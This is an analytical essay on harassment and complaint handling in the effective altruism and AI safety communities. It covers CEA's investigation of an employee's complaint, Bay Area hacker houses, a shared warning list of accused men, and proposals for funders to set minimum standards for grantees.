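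A more favourable explanation is that the appeal changed managers' minds. It gave CEA a more serious finding against Riley, and another against itself. Managers who had convinced themselves that this was a badly written HR complaint might have reconsidered when an outsider called it sexual harassment. But Lorenz's account suggests that Riley had already left when Lorenz received the report, so CEA may have acted before the investigator formally delivered his conclusions. Neither she nor Robinson gives a date.

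The new finding, the prospect of publicity and the senior man's intervention could all have contributed. If publicity was decisive, the result is less encouraging for others. Lorenz writes well, had been involved in EA for six years, and had friends who spent hours teaching her UK law. A new employee without those advantages might have had to accept the first outcome.

### Did HR procedure cause the delay?

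Robinson's explanation is that CEA concentrated on Riley's complaint. Employers have to keep complaints confidential and avoid retaliating against the people who make them, or staff will be afraid to come forward. He said this made CEA "too focused on following a standard HR process", and that several staff members made a significant error by not investigating what Riley had written about Lorenz. He wrote that CEA should have started an investigation without waiting for her.

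One commenter went further in CEA's defence, arguing that not telling Lorenz and not acting against Riley was consistent with proper HR handling, because an employer doesn't tip off the subject of a complaint. But nobody has established that Lorenz was the subject of a complaint, and her partner says that in nine months nobody at CEA raised any concern with her about her behaviour.

Lorenz replied to Robinson the same day that his explanation was "completely illogical". In her view, the document contained two separate matters, Riley's complaint and his treatment of her, and CEA should have handled them separately. She described what HR could have done on the first day:

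1. Tell Riley not to share the document any further, and restrict access to it.
2. Ask him to rewrite the complaint without personal information about other employees.
3. Investigate the complaint.
4. Deal with what he had written about her as a possible case of harassment.

This is more convincing than Robinson's account. Confidentiality can explain why HR did not tell Lorenz what Riley was complaining about, but not why HR did not ask Riley to remove a description of her rape, since that request would not have revealed anything to anyone. The duty to avoid retaliation would not have prevented the request either, because it protects a complainant for raising a concern in good faith but does not cover everything he writes about other people while doing so.

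Robinson's explanation may still accurately describe what people were thinking. If they read the document as a complaint to process, they may have skimmed past the material that was not part of the complaint, or assumed that HR was dealing with it. At least one recipient saw that something was wrong and told Lorenz. She apparently felt safer doing that in secret than raising it with management.

### Who spread the document

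By the end of the appeal, at least 11 CEA employees, more than a fifth of the staff, had access to the document. Riley sent it to the first five. HR then gave it to the chief operating officer, who had just joined, and it also went to the in-house legal team.

Another commenter argued that only Riley had shared it inappropriately, since senior managers and lawyers would need to judge whether it was harassment. That argument is reasonable for the lawyers who worked on the case after August 2025, and the total of 11 probably includes some of them. The argument is less convincing for the chief operating officer, who received it as part of Riley's complaint, before anyone was investigating harassment, and did not need the passages about Lorenz to handle that complaint. Other commenters thought data protection law required HR to redact those passages first.

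Riley wrote the document and sent it to several people at once. HR and management left it in circulation and passed on an unedited copy. Lorenz objects most strongly to Robinson having read it, because he was the chief executive and in charge of everyone who might have acted on her behalf.

### The reforms in practice

On October 28, 2024, weeks before Riley sent the document, Robinson published *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. He was then running both CEA and the American half of EV, and CEA was still legally part of EV. He described the revised policies on harassment and misconduct that followed the Cotton-Barratt case. One aim was that a designated contact person should know how to respond when somebody approaches them.

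| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| More contact people to whom staff could report harassment | Riley himself sent the document to several of them, and none reported it |
| Managers had to act on suspected harassment or face discipline | None acted, and the first investigation did not examine them |
| An anonymous form for contacting EV's executives | Robinson was one of those executives and already had the document |
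| The Community Health team | It got the teams into separate rooms, and then CEA asked it to stay out |
| An appeal to the board | It led to the second investigation |

Robinson had admitted that having separate policies on misconduct, grievances and harassment might confuse someone unsure whether to report, and that EV had stopped giving priority to regular reminders about its policies while its projects were leaving. Better reminders might have helped a little. But Lorenz doubts that the policies were ambiguous, and it seems unlikely that a manager needed a reminder that this document was a problem.

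The reforms mostly responded to cases in which the people with the power to act did not know what had happened, as at CFAR and, by EV's own findings, in the Cotton-Barratt case. More contact people and clearer escalation rules are sensible answers to that problem. But in Lorenz's case the chief executive and HR knew immediately, and only the board was left to escalate to.

CEA said it had not investigated its own managers because doing so would cause delay, and it wanted to finish quickly for Lorenz's benefit. Nobody asked her whether she wanted this. CEA could have handled her complaint about Riley first and then given the question of the managers to an outsider. By leaving that question out, CEA made its own disciplinary rule meaningless in the first case where it might have applied to senior staff.

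There was a reasonable argument for keeping the Community Health team out of the case, because it would have been investigating its own chief executive, a conflict of interest that Wise and Gooen had warned about in 2023. But CEA left the case with HR, which had the same conflict. An outside investigator on call, as Wise and Gooen had suggested, could have taken the case as soon as Lorenz went to Community Health, perhaps six months before she filed her formal complaint.

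### Are formal institutions the cure?

Many complaints in EA and AI safety have nobody to decide them, but this case is strong evidence that having HR staff, written policies and someone in charge is not enough to protect people. CEA had all of these, and Lorenz and Riley both worked there. Research on universities supports the same conclusion.

Formal procedures still helped Lorenz. As an employee, she could appeal to a legal definition, the board could commission an investigation, and CEA had reason to settle her potential claims. About six months after her formal complaint, she had two findings, an apology, compensation and the freedom to publish. The women in the San Francisco house had no comparable process, and neither did Alice and Chloe. A researcher living on a grant would have had few of the same rights if a colleague of her funder had written such a document about her.

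The second investigation, in which the investigator answered to the board and did his own interviews, helped Lorenz most. The comparison suggests that an organisation should bring in an outsider whenever senior managers are witnesses or have a stake in the findings, though this is a single case and the threat of publicity may have influenced the outcome. The organisation could list in advance the people whose involvement requires an outsider, so that those managers don't have to recognise their own conflicts of interest.

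Some commenters blamed inexperience and urged EA organisations to hire HR professionals from elsewhere. One pointed out that the new HR manager could make a big difference if CEA's HR staff had little outside experience, but might not prevent another failure if they already had a lot. CEA has not said how much they had.

Lorenz puts more weight on culture. She says that CEA staff, especially its lawyers, kept returning to what Riley had intended and seemed to take his word. She argues that an organisation that assumes everyone is well-intentioned and honest about their motives will almost never find abuse. Under British law, conduct can be harassment because of its effect, whatever its purpose. CEA's defenders often told her that they valued openness with managers. She answers that her own team at CEA was just as open, and she knows of no harassment there.

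CEA's later measures address both problems to some extent. Besides appointing the new HR manager, it has started training staff, as the investigator recommended, and planned further hires. Robinson wrote that it would be naive to expect conventional HR training to solve everything, and that CEA also had to become more proactive. Lorenz thinks the HR appointment was an excellent decision but the new policy is ineffective. The training for managers has the best support from research, since Dobbin and Kalev found better results when firms trained managers than when they trained all employees. CEA has published nothing showing whether its staff now find it safer to report.

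A comment under Lorenz's post offers some evidence in the other direction. The commenter knew of similar and worse incidents elsewhere in EA, AI safety and the rationalist community, and wrote that they had planned to report them to CEA, but "not anymore." The reports would presumably have gone to the Community Health team, which had tried to help Lorenz before CEA asked it to stop.

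## Hacker houses, private lists and the call for minimum standards, 2026

In September 2026, seven months after Lorenz published her account of CEA, the press turned its attention to hacker houses, which have no HR department or board to appeal to. A hacker house is a shared home where start-up founders, engineers and researchers live and often work. The organisers rent out rooms and hold parties and events that bring in investors and employers. People trying to get into the AI industry have good reason to live in one, because they can meet co-founders and investors there. A woman who has to leave because of a housemate loses access to those contacts as well as her room.

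### AGI House

On September 21, The New York Times published an investigation of these houses, based on police and court files and interviews with more than 20 people who work in AI. The investigation identified at least 10 such houses in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that sexual harassment cases and rape allegations had arisen at some of them. Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026) summarises the findings.

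The best-known hacker house is AGI House, a rented mansion in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) A former Google researcher opened it in 2022 as NeoGenesis, and residents paid up to $10,000 a month for a room. He had earlier co-founded Genesis, a house in San Francisco. One entrepreneur, now 19, told the Times that he used to sneak into gatherings there when he was about 13.

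According to a June 2026 headline on The Information's *Ai Research* page, AGI House alumni had raised $25 million for a new fund. A founder who fell out with a housemate could therefore meet him again as an investor.

It has also been unclear who is in charge of AGI House. Bloomberg Law's *‘AGI House’ AI Event Trademark Fight Expands With Countersuit* (2025) describes a federal court dispute over the right to use the name. The man who opened the mansion says he hired the other party as house manager, and that the manager then took the brand for his own company. No court had ruled on this when Bloomberg Law reported it. A resident with a complaint would also need to know which of them ran the house.

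Hillsborough police logged 37 incidents at AGI House from 2022 onwards. At least 17 were complaints about large parties and events. In 2025 the police also received at least four requests to check on someone's welfare, and if the log includes those, no more than 16 incidents remain for everything else. Later articles put the total beside a rape allegation from a different house, which makes it look like a count of sexual misconduct. The log is also a poor measure of harassment because an entry shows only that somebody contacted the police, and harassment not reported to them is missing from it.

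One of them does concern sexual pressure. A woman called the police at 2:22 a.m. from a ride-hailing car and said that a male resident had trapped her at the house. The police report records her allegation that he kept trying to persuade her to have sex, that she kept refusing, and that she got away by climbing over a gate.

### How the organisers responded

Yehong Zhu, founder of the AI start-up Zette, told police in December 2021 that a former member of the Genesis house had raped and assaulted her. The case is still open, and she says the police have not found or arrested him. According to Tech Times UK's *Female Tech Workers Warn Each Other* (2026), she also says a house organiser discouraged her from going to the police, and that people she approached did not help find the man.

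bdnews24's *Silicon Valley women share list of sexual misconduct allegations* (2026) relays two more accounts, which former residents of other houses gave to the New York Post. A woman who had lived at The Muse alleged that a man had sex with her while she was heavily impaired by ketamine. She said an organiser played down her account and suggested mediation. The Muse did not respond to the Post's request for comment. A former resident of Launch House said that after women there raised concerns about a man, the founders removed him and changed the locks.

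Mediation can help housemates who disagree about noise or rent, but after an alleged assault it means asking a woman to negotiate with the man she has accused, who may still live down the corridor. Changing the locks protects the residents that night without anyone having to decide what happened. It is also hard on a man who has done nothing wrong, so the organisers should hear his side soon afterwards. In both cases, the people who controlled the rooms chose the response, and nobody outside the house had to approve it.

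### Start-ups and AI safety

Hacker houses belong mainly to the start-up scene, which only partly overlaps with AI safety. Their residents mostly need investors, while AI safety nonprofits and independent researchers need grants. Bloomberg's 2023 feature covered different houses. A passage quoted in the EA Forum post *abuse in lesswrong and rationalist communities in bloomberg* describes young women who came for the ideas and then joined the social scene, often through parties at EA or rationalist group houses.

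The AGI House investigation cannot show how common harassment is in AI safety, but it offers some evidence about the cause. If women report similar trouble in houses where few people share EA's beliefs and the money comes from many investors, the mixture of housing, work and funding is a likelier explanation than anything peculiar to EA. A handful of press reports can't establish the cause, but they are consistent with the view of the researcher Lucretia, who in 2023 blamed the wider AI and start-up scene.

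### The private list

On September 24, three days after the Times investigation, the New York Post reported that women in Silicon Valley were sharing a private spreadsheet of men accused of sexual misconduct. *Private List Warns Woman of "Over a Hundred" Allegedly Predatory Men* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes the report. The entries include allegations of drugging, sexual assault and rape, and the Post's sources said the accused included prominent investors. The Post could not verify the accounts and did not identify any of the men.

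The size of the list is uncertain. Some articles describe more than 100 men and others more than 100 allegations, while a woman the organisers had invited to add her story spoke of "hundreds of cases". All three descriptions could be accurate if several women named the same man.

Women told the Post that they often avoided the police because they feared for their careers. One worried that if she pursued her case and lost, "I would be blacklisted from every investor in town". She is in the same position as Beth in the earlier example, but with investors instead of employers.

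The list is a written whisper network, and it does some things better than any formal process. A woman can check a name an hour before a meeting. Women can protect themselves without first proving anything to a committee, and contributors do not have to face the men they accused. The list also works across employers and houses, which no HR department can do.

But the list protects only women who know it exists. The woman invited to contribute said she had found out about it "because I started asking around". A newcomer to San Francisco would not know whom to ask, and newcomers are the people most likely to accept an invitation from a stranger who offers to introduce them to investors. A woman who does see the list may also wrongly assume that a man who isn't on it is safe, when his absence may mean only that nobody he harassed knew the women who keep it.

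The accused men can't reply, since most of them presumably don't know what the entries say, or that they are on the list. Readers also can't easily judge an entry. If three women each write down what they heard from the same friend, the spreadsheet shows three accounts of one event. Callisto's sealed reports avoid some of these problems, but other people get no warning while a report is waiting for a match.

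If a list leaked, the men named on it could lose investors over accusations nobody has checked, and details of an incident could reveal which woman reported it. The list's keepers could lower these risks by recording whether each account is first-hand, dating it, and removing entries when the contributor asks. They could also put women who have named the same man in touch, if all of them agree, so that those who want to can make a complaint together.

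### The dispute about parties

Two months later, the argument moved to private sex parties in the Bay Area. *'Horrifying'* (Sibarium, 2026), a Washington Free Beacon report, cites critics who said the parties attracted so many Anthropic and OpenAI employees that women in AI felt professional pressure to attend. It also mentions a woman who says someone sexually assaulted her at one of the parties. Anthropic told the Free Beacon that it does not comment on individual employees.

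Elizabeth Nolan Brown replied two days later in Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026). She saw no evidence that leaders or anyone else at the companies had pressured female employees to attend, and she thought the talk of workplace pressure made gossip look like news. She is right about the evidence. Tech Times UK's *Women in AI Say They Felt Pressured To Attend 'Consensual Non-Consent' Parties* (2026) also notes that the Free Beacon did not show who applied the pressure, or that any woman's career suffered after she declined.

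Her reply mostly concerns employers, though, and much of the influence in AI safety belongs to people who employ nobody. The Free Beacon's most specific evidence was a public comment by an independent AI safety researcher, who wrote that he thinks more highly of AI safety experts if he learns they go to these parties. One man's opinion doesn't establish a hiring practice, but if a grantmaker asked him to recommend someone, a woman who didn't go could lose out even if nobody had pressured her.

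The concern predates the Free Beacon's report. In May 2024 Sonia Joseph, a doctoral researcher at the AI institute Mila in Quebec, wrote on X that such parties, and heavy drug use among some elite AI researchers, had been bad for women. She described social circles around early OpenAI employees and other entrepreneurs without naming anyone. She also alleged that when she once tried to raise these problems, three researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic debated in a shared document whether she was mentally ill. Salon's *“Coercive climate” of Silicon Valley’s AI boom fuels “troubling” sex parties* reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

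Joseph (2024) wrote in *CNC, LSD, and AGI* that what trusting adults do in private was none of her business. She objected that the guests at San Francisco parties often include colleagues and potential investors, which gives newcomers and others with little influence a reason to sexualise themselves to get access. She saw some overlap with the rationalists. Her claim is more careful than the Free Beacon's, although it too rests on what she saw and heard.

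A funder can deal with this without banning private parties by telling its staff and advisers to ignore applicants' sex lives when evaluating applications. That rule would protect people whether or not they attend the parties.

### The call for incident reports

On October 25, 2026, three people in the field, Lorenz, Sarah Gokhale and a doctoral student named Geetha, asked others to tell them about harassment and discrimination (Lorenz, 2026, *Discrimination in AI safety*). Geetha had supported Gokhale through a complaint at CEA, and Gokhale says she left her job there because of how CEA handled it. Gokhale also says she sees harassment and discrimination in AI safety every week.

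They want first-hand accounts, or second-hand ones from people who witnessed the incident or have evidence of it. Someone who wants to take part fills in a form and then has a 30-minute call with one of the three. The rules on confidentiality are:

- She must give her name to the person she speaks to, but can stay anonymous to the other two.
- She decides what they may share and how widely. For example, she could let them name an organisation but not her.
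- She can change her mind at any time.
- The only exception is an imminent threat to somebody's safety, in which case they would warn that person.
- If she has told any of them about an incident before, they leave it out unless she asks them to include it.

This is a considerable improvement on an anonymous spreadsheet, because one of the three has spoken to the source of every account, but it still depends on people trusting those three. The project has no funding and no link to any organisation, but Gokhale is Events Lead at Coefficient Giving and Lorenz now works for FAR.AI, which Coefficient supports. A woman with a complaint about a Coefficient grantmaker might reasonably hesitate to tell either of them. The three acknowledge that some people won't want to talk to any of them, and hope to offer one or two other people later.

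Their collection can show what goes wrong after someone complains, which is what they need, but not how common harassment is, because people with bad experiences are the most likely to respond. They should give an organisation a fixed period to answer before publishing an incident that identifies it. Pace's dispute with Nonlinear shows how quickly a few wrong details can dominate the whole argument.

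### What funders could require

The three want to use the accounts to persuade funders, including Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to set minimum standards for the organisations they support. They say they lack full details of the funders' existing standards but are disappointed by what they know. They also plan an open letter for professionals in the field to sign.

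Their recommendations will cover policies, conflicts of interest in complaints, support for people who report, and codes of conduct at events and coworking spaces. The cases since 2018 suggest what a grant condition could say in practice:

| The organisation would have to | Where this would have helped |
|---|---|
| Name someone outside it who takes complaints from staff, contractors and unpaid fellows | Nonlinear, where the complaints were about the founders |
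| Hire an outside investigator when a senior manager is accused or is a witness | CEA, in its first investigation of Lorenz's complaint |
| Pay for people it houses to move out if they complain | Leverage and Nonlinear |
| Keep staff away from complaints about their friends, partners and housemates | CEA, in the Cotton-Barratt case |
| Finish an investigation even if the accused person resigns | Universities whose scientists left before an inquiry ended |

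The strongest argument for such a condition is that it would not depend on employment law. A funder can require protection for people the law often leaves out, such as contractors, visiting fellows and conference guests, and for staff of American nonprofits too small for Title VII to cover. It can also reach much of the field quickly, because Coefficient supplies so much of the money that changing its standard grant agreement would affect more organisations than years of persuading them one at a time.

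It need not cost much either. Suppose a funder has 200 grantees, one in twenty needs an outside investigator each year, and an investigation costs $30,000. The annual bill would be $300,000, or 0.03 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. The funder should pay it directly, because a nonprofit with four staff may otherwise put off hiring an investigator until it has the money.

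Minimum standards are most likely to fail by becoming paperwork. Auditors found that many NSF grantees could not produce the conference policy NSF required, and CEA had plenty of policies when Riley sent his document. A funder learns little from reading a grantee's policy. It would learn more by asking everyone whose salary it pays, once a year and in confidence, whether they know whom to tell about harassment and what they think would happen if they reported it. In a team of four, anyone could guess who had written a critical answer, so the funder would have to combine the answers from many small grantees.

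A grant condition, like the science funders' rules, can also discourage complaints, because a director who fears losing the grant has a reason to suppress them. Funders can reduce this risk by promising never to hold a complaint against a grantee that handles it properly, and by continuing to fund the team if its leader has to leave.

This would also give the funder more power. A nonprofit that Coefficient considers unsafe might not survive, and a person reported to Coefficient over an unproven allegation might not get hired anywhere. Funders should therefore ask for names only after an investigation has upheld a complaint and the accused has had a chance to answer. The condition should also require the funder to provide an outside person to hear grantees' complaints about the funder's staff.

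At the start of December, the call was less than six weeks old. It will take time to tell whether any resulting recommendations or changes to grant agreements work.

Grant conditions would not protect most residents of hacker houses, because the houses are funded by rent and private backers. Those backers could set similar conditions. Landymore writes that some of the industry's top figures typically support these houses, and since 2018 Y Combinator has had a formal way to report investors who harass its founders. A backer could start by requiring each house to give new residents the phone number of someone who lives elsewhere and has the authority to remove a resident.
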